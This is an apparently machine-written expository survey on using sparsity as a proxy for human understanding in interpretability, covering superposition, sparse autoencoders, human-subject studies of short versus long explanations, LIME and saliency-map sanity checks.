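# Sparsity as a Proxy for Human Understanding of Model Internals

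## What sparsity measures and why it stands in for understanding

Something is sparse if it has few nonzero or active parts. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs, often use sparsity as a proxy for ease of understanding. When they want an account of a model that people can follow, they usually look for one with fewer parts. This raises the questions of whether such an account helps people understand the model better and whether it describes what the model computes.

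### Four things that can be sparse

Sparsity can refer to several counts. One is the number of input features, the variables fed to a model, that appear in an explanation. A bank's model might use two hundred facts about a loan applicant, and a sparse explanation of a refusal would include only three of them. Lasso regression, a standard statistical method, makes the model itself sparse by shrinking most coefficients of a linear formula to zero.

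The activity inside a neural network can also be sparse. Researchers often rewrite a layer's activations (the numbers its units output on a given input) in terms of a larger set of learned units called latents. They then measure sparsity by counting how many latents are active on each token, the word or word fragment that a language model handles at one step. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts (nodes) and connections (edges) that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark. A circuit is sparse if it has few nodes or few edges. A network's weights, the learned numbers that set how strongly one part affects another, are sparse if few of them are nonzero.

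In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao distinguished three kinds of sparsity in a network. Activation sparsity means that each feature, a concept or variable the model represents, is active only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most others, and weight sparsity means that most weights are zero. Weight sparsity guarantees circuit sparsity if we treat the network's own neurons and channels as the features. Activation sparsity does not, because a feature that is active on one token in ten thousand may still feed into thousands of features in the next layer. The drawback of weight sparsity is the compute needed for training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with as few as one nonzero weight in a thousand, but even they call circuit size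 "only a proxy for interpretability" in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

Sparsity counts are not directly comparable when they count different things. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) asked how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes, the stored examples that some models use for comparison. One prototype can hold far more information than one feature, so three prototypes may be harder to understand than ten features.

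### L0 and L1

The L0 of a vector is the number of nonzero entries, and the L1 is the sum of the entries' absolute values. For the vector (0, 6, 0, 0, 2), L0 is 2 and L1 is 8. Dividing every entry by 10 lowers L1 to 0.8 but leaves L0 at 2. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) has an L0 of 5 and an L1 of 5, so by L1 it is sparser than (0, 6, 0, 0, 2), even though none of its entries is zero.

For a dictionary of latents, L0 usually means the average number of latents active per token. This average equals the sum of the latents' firing rates, so dictionaries with very different firing rates can have the same L0. A dictionary of 4,000 latents has an L0 of 40 if each latent fires on 1% of tokens, but also if 40 latents fire on every token and the other 3,960 never fire.

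Researchers care about L0, the number of nonzero activations, but have often added L1, the sum of absolute activations, to the training loss as a stand-in. Gradient descent changes a network's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Reducing an activation from 6 to 5.9 lowers L1 by 0.1 but leaves L0 unchanged, so L0 gives gradient descent no direction to follow.

### Superposition

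The main theoretical reason to expect a sparse account to be true is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with colour. If one number records red and another records blue, purple is the point (1, 1), so three colours share two dimensions. Superposition would explain why many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. (A monosemantic unit responds to only one.) *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

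In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in small networks that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

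The price is interference. Suppose that feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ and a direction $w_i$ of length one, and that the network stores the sum of all the scaled directions as $h$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes out what happens when one reads feature $i$ back by projecting $h$ onto its direction:

$$r_i = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reading and $c_{ij}$ is the inner product of $w_i$ and $w_j$, which is zero when the two directions are perpendicular. The reading equals the true strength plus cross-talk from the other features present. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have an inner product of about 0.31 and the others about −0.81. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the remaining two. A cut-off slightly above 0.31 then removes every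 false reading. When several features occur together, their cross-talk adds up and a cut-off may not be enough. This problem is tolerable when features are rare. If each feature is present one time in ten, independently of the others, a feature that is present is the only one about 66% of the time.

If language models store features in this way, their dense activations are compressed versions of something sparse, and a method that looks for sparse descriptions has a chance of recovering what the model represents. This argument depends heavily on that assumption, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results extend to real networks.

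Units can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent polysemantic units by training models with sparse activations, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. That removed superposition, but some neurons remained polysemantic. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and must handle four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Because sparse activations alone did not give each neuron a single meaning, the group turned to rewriting the activations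 of an ordinary model after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The tool for this rewriting is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that expresses a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It takes in an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model. The encoder computes a strength for each latent, by taking a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, adding a constant and replacing negative results with zero:

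$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

There are usually many more latents than entries in $x$, and most of the strengths in $f$ should come out as zero. Each latent also has a direction of its own, a column of the matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

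Training adjusts both halves to lower a loss with two parts:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The SAE's training loss combines the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the original activation and its copy, with a sparsity penalty. The number $\lambda$ sets how much error to trade for a smaller penalty. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. Researchers then read the passages on which a latent fires and try to name the latent.

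Reconstruction alone does not determine the dictionary, so a sparsity penalty is added. Zhao gives the example of two latents that are always active together. Rotating their directions within the plane they span and adjusting their strengths to match gives the same reconstruction from latents with quite different meanings. If examples tend to use one direction at a time, most rotations would make the code denser, so the penalty selects the original pair. The penalty cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data, because no reconstruction objective can distinguish them without further assumptions.

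L1 is a flawed stand-in for L0. It shrinks latents that should be active as well as silencing those that should not. For one latent whose direction has length one and whose correct strength is $a$, minimising $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 1$ a strength of 3 comes out as 2.5. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) also points out that an SAE can lower L1 by scaling its encoder down and its decoder up, without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. The usual remedy for this is to fix the length of the decoder's directions.

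Newer designs control the count more directly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied TopK to language models. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is $k$ by construction. JumpReLU (Rajamanoharan and colleagues) gives each latent a learned threshold and zeroes anything below it. It trains the thresholds with a penalty on L0 itself, using an approximate gradient. Learned thresholds can miss the target L0. In a test with heavy added noise, *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recorded an L0 of 122 against a target of 256.

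None of these losses has a term for whether a person can name a latent or for how the rest of the model uses the activation. Any improvement in either is a by-product of optimizing for reconstruction and sparsity.

### What counts as understanding

"Human understanding" can be tested if it is defined as success at a task. In forward simulation, Doshi-Velez and Kim's term, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Success at this task is the usual measure of simulatability. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would need to change for the model to give a different one. Other experiments test whether an explanation helps people spot the model's errors. The details vary by study. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions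 about a formula's output, along with what-if questions about how the formula behaves as one variable moves through a range. Earlier work had measured the distance between a person's estimate and the true output.

The test for understanding a latent is whether someone with a short description of it can tell when it fires. Language models now often take the person's place, and the result is an automated interpretability score. A reader might know exactly when a latent fires without knowing what the model does with it.

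Faithfulness, a separate property, is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the model performs, not just its outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and note that either can exist without the other. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every explanation would be false by design.

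Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Tests of faithfulness have to intervene on the model instead, for example by deleting the parts an explanation names and checking whether the output changes. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out.

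Researchers in this field do not use terms uniformly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call an SAE "faithful" when its reconstruction error is low. This is a weaker property, because low error shows that the dictionary has kept most of the information in an activation, but not whether the model computes with the same units.

### Why a count replaces the people

Using sparsity as a proxy assumes that a sparse account is both easier to understand and closer to what the model does. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) links the two, stating that fewer parameters can make a model easier to understand and thereby raise its "descriptive accuracy", which is how well an interpretation captures the relationships a model has learned. The paper adds the conditions that the underlying relationship should be sparse and that the selected parameters should not change when the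 data change slightly.

Their discussion concerns linear models, where the second link needs almost no further assumption because the coefficients are the model, so reading them correctly is reading the model. An SAE is a separate network that reconstructs the activations of the model being studied, and its latents may be few and easy to name without being the units that model uses. For SAEs, the second link therefore depends on something like the superposition hypothesis being true.

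The argument for the first link rests on the limits of working memory. Ten thousand features form about 50 million pairs, too many for anyone to keep track of how they all interact, while twenty active features form only 190. But a low count does not make the parts intelligible, and which count matters is not always clear. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. By that standard, he denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are inherently interpretable. A linear model with enough variables, or a deep enough tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The number of steps in one prediction can also be much smaller than the size of the whole model. A full binary tree twenty levels deep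 reaches any one decision in twenty comparisons but has more than a million end points, so a person could follow a single prediction without understanding the tree as a whole.

Researchers use the count anyway, for practical reasons. Experiments with people take time, money and often the approval of an ethics board. The largest SAE of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues has 16 million latents, and at one minute per latent, a single rater working 2,000 hours a year would need about 133 years to look at each of them once. Ratings also cannot serve directly as a training signal. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024), which proposes replacing the count with description length, notes that ratings from people or automated methods are not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot work on them. L0 is not differentiable either, so an L1 penalty used in its place is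 a proxy for L0, which is itself a proxy for human understanding.

Optimising a proxy hard enough can defeat its purpose. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token (an L0 of 1), by keeping a separate latent for each possible activation. It would reveal no structure. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single, easily computed measure of whether their SAEs were working and found none that satisfied them, so they relied on a mix of manual inspection, firing rates, reconstruction error and toy models with known answers.

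Doshi-Velez and Kim accept proxies but consider them most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the type of model or penalty. A paper that reports a sparser model than its rivals therefore assumes that such experiments exist and support this kind of sparsity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) is stricter and accepts proxy tests only alongside human studies. But validation on people can support only the first of the two links. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, human ratings cannot establish the second.

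## Experiments with people who read short and long explanations

Researchers have tested whether people understand a model better from a short explanation than from a long one. Most of these experiments have used small models and paid participants recruited online. The results give some support for using sparsity as a proxy for understanding, but how much depends on the task.

### Two features or eight

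*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The researchers registered their hypotheses before each experiment. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression model, which multiplies each input feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results.

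The experiment independently varied how many input features the model used and whether participants saw its coefficients or only its predictions. One model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The other used eight, including those two, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. All participants saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions were identical with one exception, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

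The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group who worked without a model. After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The gap between their guess and the prediction measures how well they could simulate the model, and the gap between their own estimate and the prediction measures how closely they followed it.

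People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model simulated it best. Showing the coefficients helped only with this smaller model, and people who saw eight coefficients did worse than any other group, including those who saw none. With two features, a person can do the sum mentally, adding $350,000 for each bathroom, $1,000 for each square foot, and a constant. Few people are likely to attempt the calculation with eight.

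Participants who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were better at simulating the model, but they followed its predictions no more closely than participants who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied its predictions.

The last two apartments tested whether people would correct a large error by the model. The model valued bathrooms so highly that it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, adding $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms alone. People who could see the coefficients deviated less from this prediction than people who could not, so their own estimates were worse. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no strong effect of the number of features on error correction, so the result is evidence against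 displaying a model's internals by default, but not much evidence about sparsity.

The second experiment divided the prices by ten, to bring them close to typical American ones, and gave much the same results with 750 new participants. The third, with 1,000 people, asked participants to price all twelve apartments before they knew that a model existed. This made it possible to calculate how far the model's advice moved them:

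$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $u_2$ is their final estimate and $m$ is the model's prediction. A value of 1 means the person adopted the prediction, and 0.5 means they moved halfway to it. The values again did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. This time, visible coefficients did not impair error correction, perhaps because people had already studied each apartment themselves.

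The fourth experiment tested whether coefficients draw attention away from the apartment. It used only two-feature models and 800 participants, half of whom saw a warning that certain apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw coefficients again stayed closer to the bad predictions than people who did not. With the warning, this difference disappeared for one odd apartment and was no longer significant for the other, a 350-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms.

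Besides distraction, anchoring may explain part of the gap. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. Participants who weren't shown the coefficients wrongly assumed that the model would lower its price for the strange layout, so they guessed low, and that guess may have pulled their final estimate away from the model's error and towards a sensible price. The fourth experiment left out the guessing step and still found the gap, so anchoring on the guess cannot account for all of it.

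These results come from one kind of model and one kind of decision. The two-feature model may have looked crude to people who could see six facts it didn't use. The eight-feature model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which may have looked like a mistake.

### Picking the more accurate model

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 Mechanical Turk workers explanations of two models that predict Airbnb listing prices. In each of ten trials, they asked participants which model would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Both had to price New York listings, so the New York model was the right answer.

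Each explanation was a bar chart of the most important features, with 1 to 19 bars. One group of participants saw the coefficients of a linear model fitted by lasso regression. A second group saw coefficients from ridge regression, which shrinks them without setting them to zero. A third saw values from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features. A fourth saw random numbers, as a placebo.

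The number of features had no detectable effect on whether people chose correctly. The estimate was 0.02 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. If that estimate is per added feature, the interval still includes large effects. At its upper end, going from 1 feature to 19 would add about 1.1 to the log-odds, enough to raise a 50% success rate to 75%. The same change would reduce the rate to 37% at the lower end.

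People may also have learned too little from the charts for length to matter. Those who saw random bars chose correctly 54.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for ridge, 54.2% for lasso and 61.6% for SHAP.

In this study, the "sparse" and "dense" conditions are named for the data, not the explanations. The dense data had 19 numeric features, all with values. The sparse data had eight more features, six of them categories encoded as zeros and ones. SHAP's success rate was 69.5% in the sparse condition and 52.6% in the dense one. The placebo also did better in the sparse condition, at 60.2% compared with 49.5%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with no other basis for choosing picked the model with the lower error on the screen. That rule gives the right answer on six of the ten sparse examples and five of the ten dense ones.

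### Longer rules, new concepts and repeated terms

A count gives every part of an explanation equal weight. Two studies from the same group at Harvard and Google tested which kinds of added complexity make explanations hardest for readers: *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Both used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

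The researchers wrote the rules by hand and varied them in three ways. They changed the number of lines and terms per line. They introduced new concepts, for example by defining "windy" as "coughing or checking the news" and using it in later rules. They also changed how many times each input condition appeared in the list.

Narayanan and colleagues asked participants only to check whether a recommendation was consistent with the rules. They recruited 600 people and analysed the answers of the 452 who met their criteria, mainly by passing the practice questions. Lage and colleagues recruited 900, kept 367 and added two tasks. In one, participants worked out the recommendation themselves. In the other, they judged whether changing one input would make a right recommendation wrong or a wrong one right. The table gives the results of this second study, with ranges covering the food and medicine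 versions.

| Change to the rules | Accuracy | Time for a correct answer | Rating by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | No significant effect | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds longer | Harder to use |
| One more new concept | No significant effect | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds longer | Harder to use |
| One more appearance of each condition | No significant effect | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds longer, not significant | No significant effect |

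The extra time for new concepts was significant in both versions, but the extra time for lines was significant in only one. In the earlier study, each line added more time (3.3 to 3.8 seconds), and each new concept added 4.6 to 8.4 seconds. Accuracy in that study fell slightly as the rules got longer and rose slightly with the number of new concepts, most clearly in the medical version. It may have risen because harder material makes people read more carefully.

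Longer explanations may still be harder to use, despite the weak effects of length on accuracy. Participants in both studies were told to put accuracy before speed, and those who failed the practice questions were excluded, so any added difficulty was likely to slow people down rather than make them less accurate. In the 2019 study, participants were generally less satisfied when questions took longer, but they earned a fixed sum per job, which gave them a financial reason to dislike slow questions.

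People answered faster when each rule spelled out a recurring combination of conditions than when the rules referred to it by name. The difference was 8 to 13 seconds in the 2019 study and 12 to 15 seconds in the 2018 study. Both groups of researchers had expected naming to save time. A name shortens the rules that use it, but it adds a definition that the reader has to find and remember.

This is relevant to SAEs because a dictionary of latents also shortens descriptions by introducing new units. A list of 40 active latents is quick to read only for someone who already knows what they represent. The analogy is limited because each question concerned a different alien with different rules, so participants could not reuse a concept they had learned. A researcher who sees the same latent in hundreds of passages may save as much time as they spent learning it.

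People sometimes find longer explanations more convincing. In an experiment from *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), crowd workers judged which of two rules was more plausible. They clearly preferred longer rules on two of the four datasets and did not prefer shorter rules on any. A longer rule may look better supported because it lists more reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility in this sense from faithfulness. It also differs from ease of use, since an extra condition can make a rule both more believable and slower to apply.

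### Short explanations of sparse and dense models

In the experiments with rules, the explanation was the whole model. For a neural network, a short explanation usually leaves out most of the model, and a sparse model may have an advantage because its explanation leaves out less. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) provides some of the best evidence for this.

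Researchers refitted the final layer of networks that classify images. In a standard network of this kind, the layer computes each class's score from 2,048 learned features. Refitting it with a penalty that includes an L1 term left 20 to 30 features per class. Accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

Mechanical Turk workers then saw five of the features that a layer used for some class, along with each feature's coefficient and pictures illustrating it, without being told the class. They had to choose which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% of the time for the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

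Both groups saw five features, so the length of the explanation cannot be the cause. More likely, five features explain much more of a decision that depends on 20 or 30 than of one that depends on 2,048. A separate measurement by Wong and colleagues supports this. When each layer could use only its ten most heavily weighted features for each class, the sparse layer's accuracy was still 69.8%, while the dense layer's fell to 58.5%. The dense layer did almost as well (55.2%) without those ten features, using all the others. A top-ten list for the dense layer therefore omits much of what the layer relies on.

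Another possible cause is that the sparse layer also selected features that are easier to recognise. For the class "quill", its features seemed to respond to feathery textures and glass bottles. The experiment does not separate the effect of recognisability from that of completeness. It also used a modified network, so the 63% measures how well people understood the sparse version, not the original.

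A simple and fully visible model can still be hard to predict. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) studied 173 people working with classifiers that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One classifier was linear, meaning it gave each word a coefficient and added the coefficients up. Participants guessed how it would label a review, then edited the review to make the classifier less confident. One group also saw the words highlighted according to their coefficients during training, but not during the test.

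The highlights did not improve people's guesses. Participants who had seen them were right 54.5% of the time, against 53.1% for those who had not, where chance is 50%. The highlights may have helped people with editing. In the test phase, people who had trained with highlights reduced the classifier's confidence by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 for those who had trained without them, but the 95% interval for the difference (−0.2 to 6.0) just includes zero.

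The effect was clearer for a second classifier, built on the neural language model BERT. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate it and used that model's coefficients for the highlights. They also showed some participants a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each verdict. Participants who saw both the highlights and the list reduced BERT's confidence by 23.6 points in the test phase, compared with 14.9 for those who saw only the highlights and 9.2 for those who saw no explanation. However, the participants who saw both guessed no better than those who saw no explanation.

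A short list of words is enough for someone editing a review to push a classifier in a chosen direction, because the editor needs to know only a few words that matter. Someone predicting the verdict has to weigh all the words in the review against one another. The same 40 words can therefore be a good explanation for editing a review but nearly useless for predicting the verdict.

### Which explanation suits which task

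Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested this dependence on the task directly in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*. They used explanations that assign a weight to each input feature and built versions with different properties. A sparse explanation sets some weights to zero, a faithful one reproduces the model's behaviour near the input as closely as possible, and a robust one changes little between similar inputs. Each version was as faithful as its other constraints allowed.

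The researchers first ran the experiment on simulated users, simple decision trees that learned each task from ten examples. They then tested the resulting predictions on people, who diagnosed and treated imaginary aliens. Each person received the explanation as advice from an "alien researcher". Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left a median of only 10 people for each combination of task and explanation.

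In one task, participants had to decide whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait, an alien's glow, to make a diagnosis. Faithful explanations were clearly best for this. The doctor's rule often gave glow a small weight, such as 0.05, and an explanation that rounds small influences to zero hides the evidence participants needed. One participant with sparse explanations stopped trusting the advice after noticing that it gave glow a weight of zero even in examples where the doctor had used it.

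In another task, participants predicted whether a risk score would rise or fall after one measurement changed. The score followed a general trend with small ripples. Faithful explanations described the ripple at the current point, while robust explanations described the trend, which better predicted the effect of a larger change. Across all participants, robust explanations significantly outperformed sparse ones. Among the better-scoring half, they outperformed every other type.

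The remaining task, predicting the diagnosis, required multiplying each trait by its weight and adding the results, so weights of zero reduced the work. The simulated users did equally well with sparse and faithful explanations when they could do the full calculation, and better with sparse ones when they could process only the two largest weights. Nofshin and colleagues put people under time pressure to impose a similar limit on them.

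The human results only partly fit this account. Under time pressure, sparse explanations beat faithful ones among the better-scoring half of participants, but there was no significant difference among all participants. The better-scoring half of a group of ten is only five people, and selecting them by score makes the comparison less reliable. In addition, a sparse explanation could describe the underlying function without losing accuracy. Overall, 7 of the 17 differences seen in simulated users appeared among all participants and 13 among the better-scoring half.

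Even so, the study offers a reasonable explanation for why earlier results disagreed. Sparsity saves effort, so it should help most when a task requires people to combine all the parts and they have little time or patience. Simulating the apartment model was such a task. Sparsity should help less, or do harm, when the answer depends on a small influence that the explanation omits.

*CoAX* (2026) simulated how people reason about a classifier of wine quality. Showing more attributes of each wine lowered the simulated users' understanding when they saw only the attributes, but raised it when they also saw how much each attribute contributed to the prediction. Simulations cannot establish how people behave, but the result suggests that extra features are a burden mainly when readers do not know how to use them.

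### Familiar concepts

All of these studies count parts of the explanation or the model. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that people's ability to predict an algorithm depends on how simple its behaviour is for them to think about, and that computational simplicity is a poor guide to this. On their theory, people can predict an algorithm if it tracks a concept they know, its behaviour forms one concept rather than several, and it applies that concept much as they would.

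They tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social-media posts. Each participant saw a feed of political posts ranked by one algorithm, with no description of the algorithm, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. People did best with algorithms that met all three conditions and were close to chance with algorithms that failed any of them. Some algorithms built on large language models were easier to predict than some that only counted words.

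By this standard, a network with billions of active parts can be easy to predict, and a formula with one term can be hard to predict if the reader doesn't understand the term. But the finding concerns only behaviour. A person can predict which posts a language model will label as political without knowing how the model does it. Popowski and colleagues note that a useful mental model need not describe a system's internal workings.

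The few parts in a sparse explanation can also have the wrong names. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) examined concept bottleneck models, which classify an image by first scoring a list of named concepts and then combining the scores. Recent versions use thousands of concepts, so developers add sparsity penalties to keep only a few active for each image. Such a model can have few active concepts and classify well even when those concepts are absent from the image. For example, it might mark a bird with a black beak as having a red one because that helps identify the species.

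Common measures can miss this failure. If 10 of 300 concepts apply to an image, a model that activates no concepts still gets 97% of its concept labels right. Panousis and Marcos therefore combine sparsity and classification accuracy with precision, the share of active concepts that are present in the image. In a study with people, the combined measure matched users' trust more closely than any of its components. Trust differs from understanding, but a reader who takes the concept names literally will misunderstand a model that uses those names for something else.

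### From volunteers to researchers

None of these experiments tested professional researchers reading the internals of a language model. Volunteers already know what a bathroom is, but a researcher has to work out what a latent responds to before using it in an explanation. The volunteers also spent only seconds or minutes on each question and saw only what was on the screen, while researchers can spend weeks on one behaviour, search for more examples and intervene on the model. Studies in which people rate SAE latents are closer to what researchers do, though people usually rate one latent at a time.

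The apartment study also compared only two features with eight, so it doesn't show whether a dictionary with 30 active latents per token is easier to read than one with 100. And success with the coefficients of a linear model doesn't show that an SAE's latents are the units that a language model computes with.

The measure of success in these studies may also not apply to research on a network's internals. Many of the studies ask people to predict outputs. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which used the same measure for explanations of time-series classifiers, treats prediction as only one component of understanding. Someone who studies a network's internals often wants to know why an output occurs or what would happen if a part were removed. The results of Nofshin and colleagues suggest that different explanations would suit those questions, and that searching for rare or hidden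 influences would be among the worst uses for a sparse explanation.

Limits on attention and mental arithmetic probably affect experts too. Learning new concepts should also take them effort, although practice may reduce it. Visible coefficients are less likely to harm experts' judgment. Seeing the coefficients distracted volunteers from the model's error, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used them to recognize that the model would overvalue additional bathrooms, and designed their odd apartments accordingly.

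## Sparse attributions checked against the model

A short explanation can help people with a task and still misdescribe the model. Attribution methods are useful for studying this failure because they explain one prediction at a time and usually report only a few inputs. An attribution scores each input feature (a word, a pixel, a fact about a loan applicant) by how much it contributed to the prediction. One method deletes the feature and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Another computes the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the feature.

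Scoring words by deleting them one at a time can misrepresent what a model relies on. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains "great" or "superb", and a review contains both. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the classification, so both get a score of zero, even though the classifier relies on them.

### A cap chosen for the reader

LIME is a widely used attribution method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work on any classifier. To explain the label of a text, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words removed and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model $g$ that imitates the classifier $f$ on these copies:

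$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

The first term is $g$'s error in imitating the model, weighted by $\pi_x$ so that copies closer to the original text $x$ count more. The second is infinite if $g$ uses more than $K$ words and zero otherwise. In practice, LIME picks the $K$ words with lasso regression and then fits their weights.

The cap is meant to help the reader, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that $K$ could be as large as the user can handle. The method does not tie $K$ to the number of words the classifier uses.

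A short list of words can still reveal a fault in a model. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of the prediction for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

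Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* likewise lists as a drawback that the local approximation can differ greatly from the network. The error of the fit can be measured, but a low error shows only that $g$ matches the model's outputs on altered copies of one text.

### Maps that survive random weights

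An attribution should at least depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy passed 95%. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones.

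Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradient values to zero on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps look clean and plausible, but they barely changed when the weights were randomized, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that does not use the model.

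Two other methods, which both roughly multiply the gradient by the input, had mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores, which distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately.

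Sparsity in the images helps explain the resemblance. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the background pixels are zero, so the product of gradient and input is zero there whatever the model's weights are, which makes the map sparse too.

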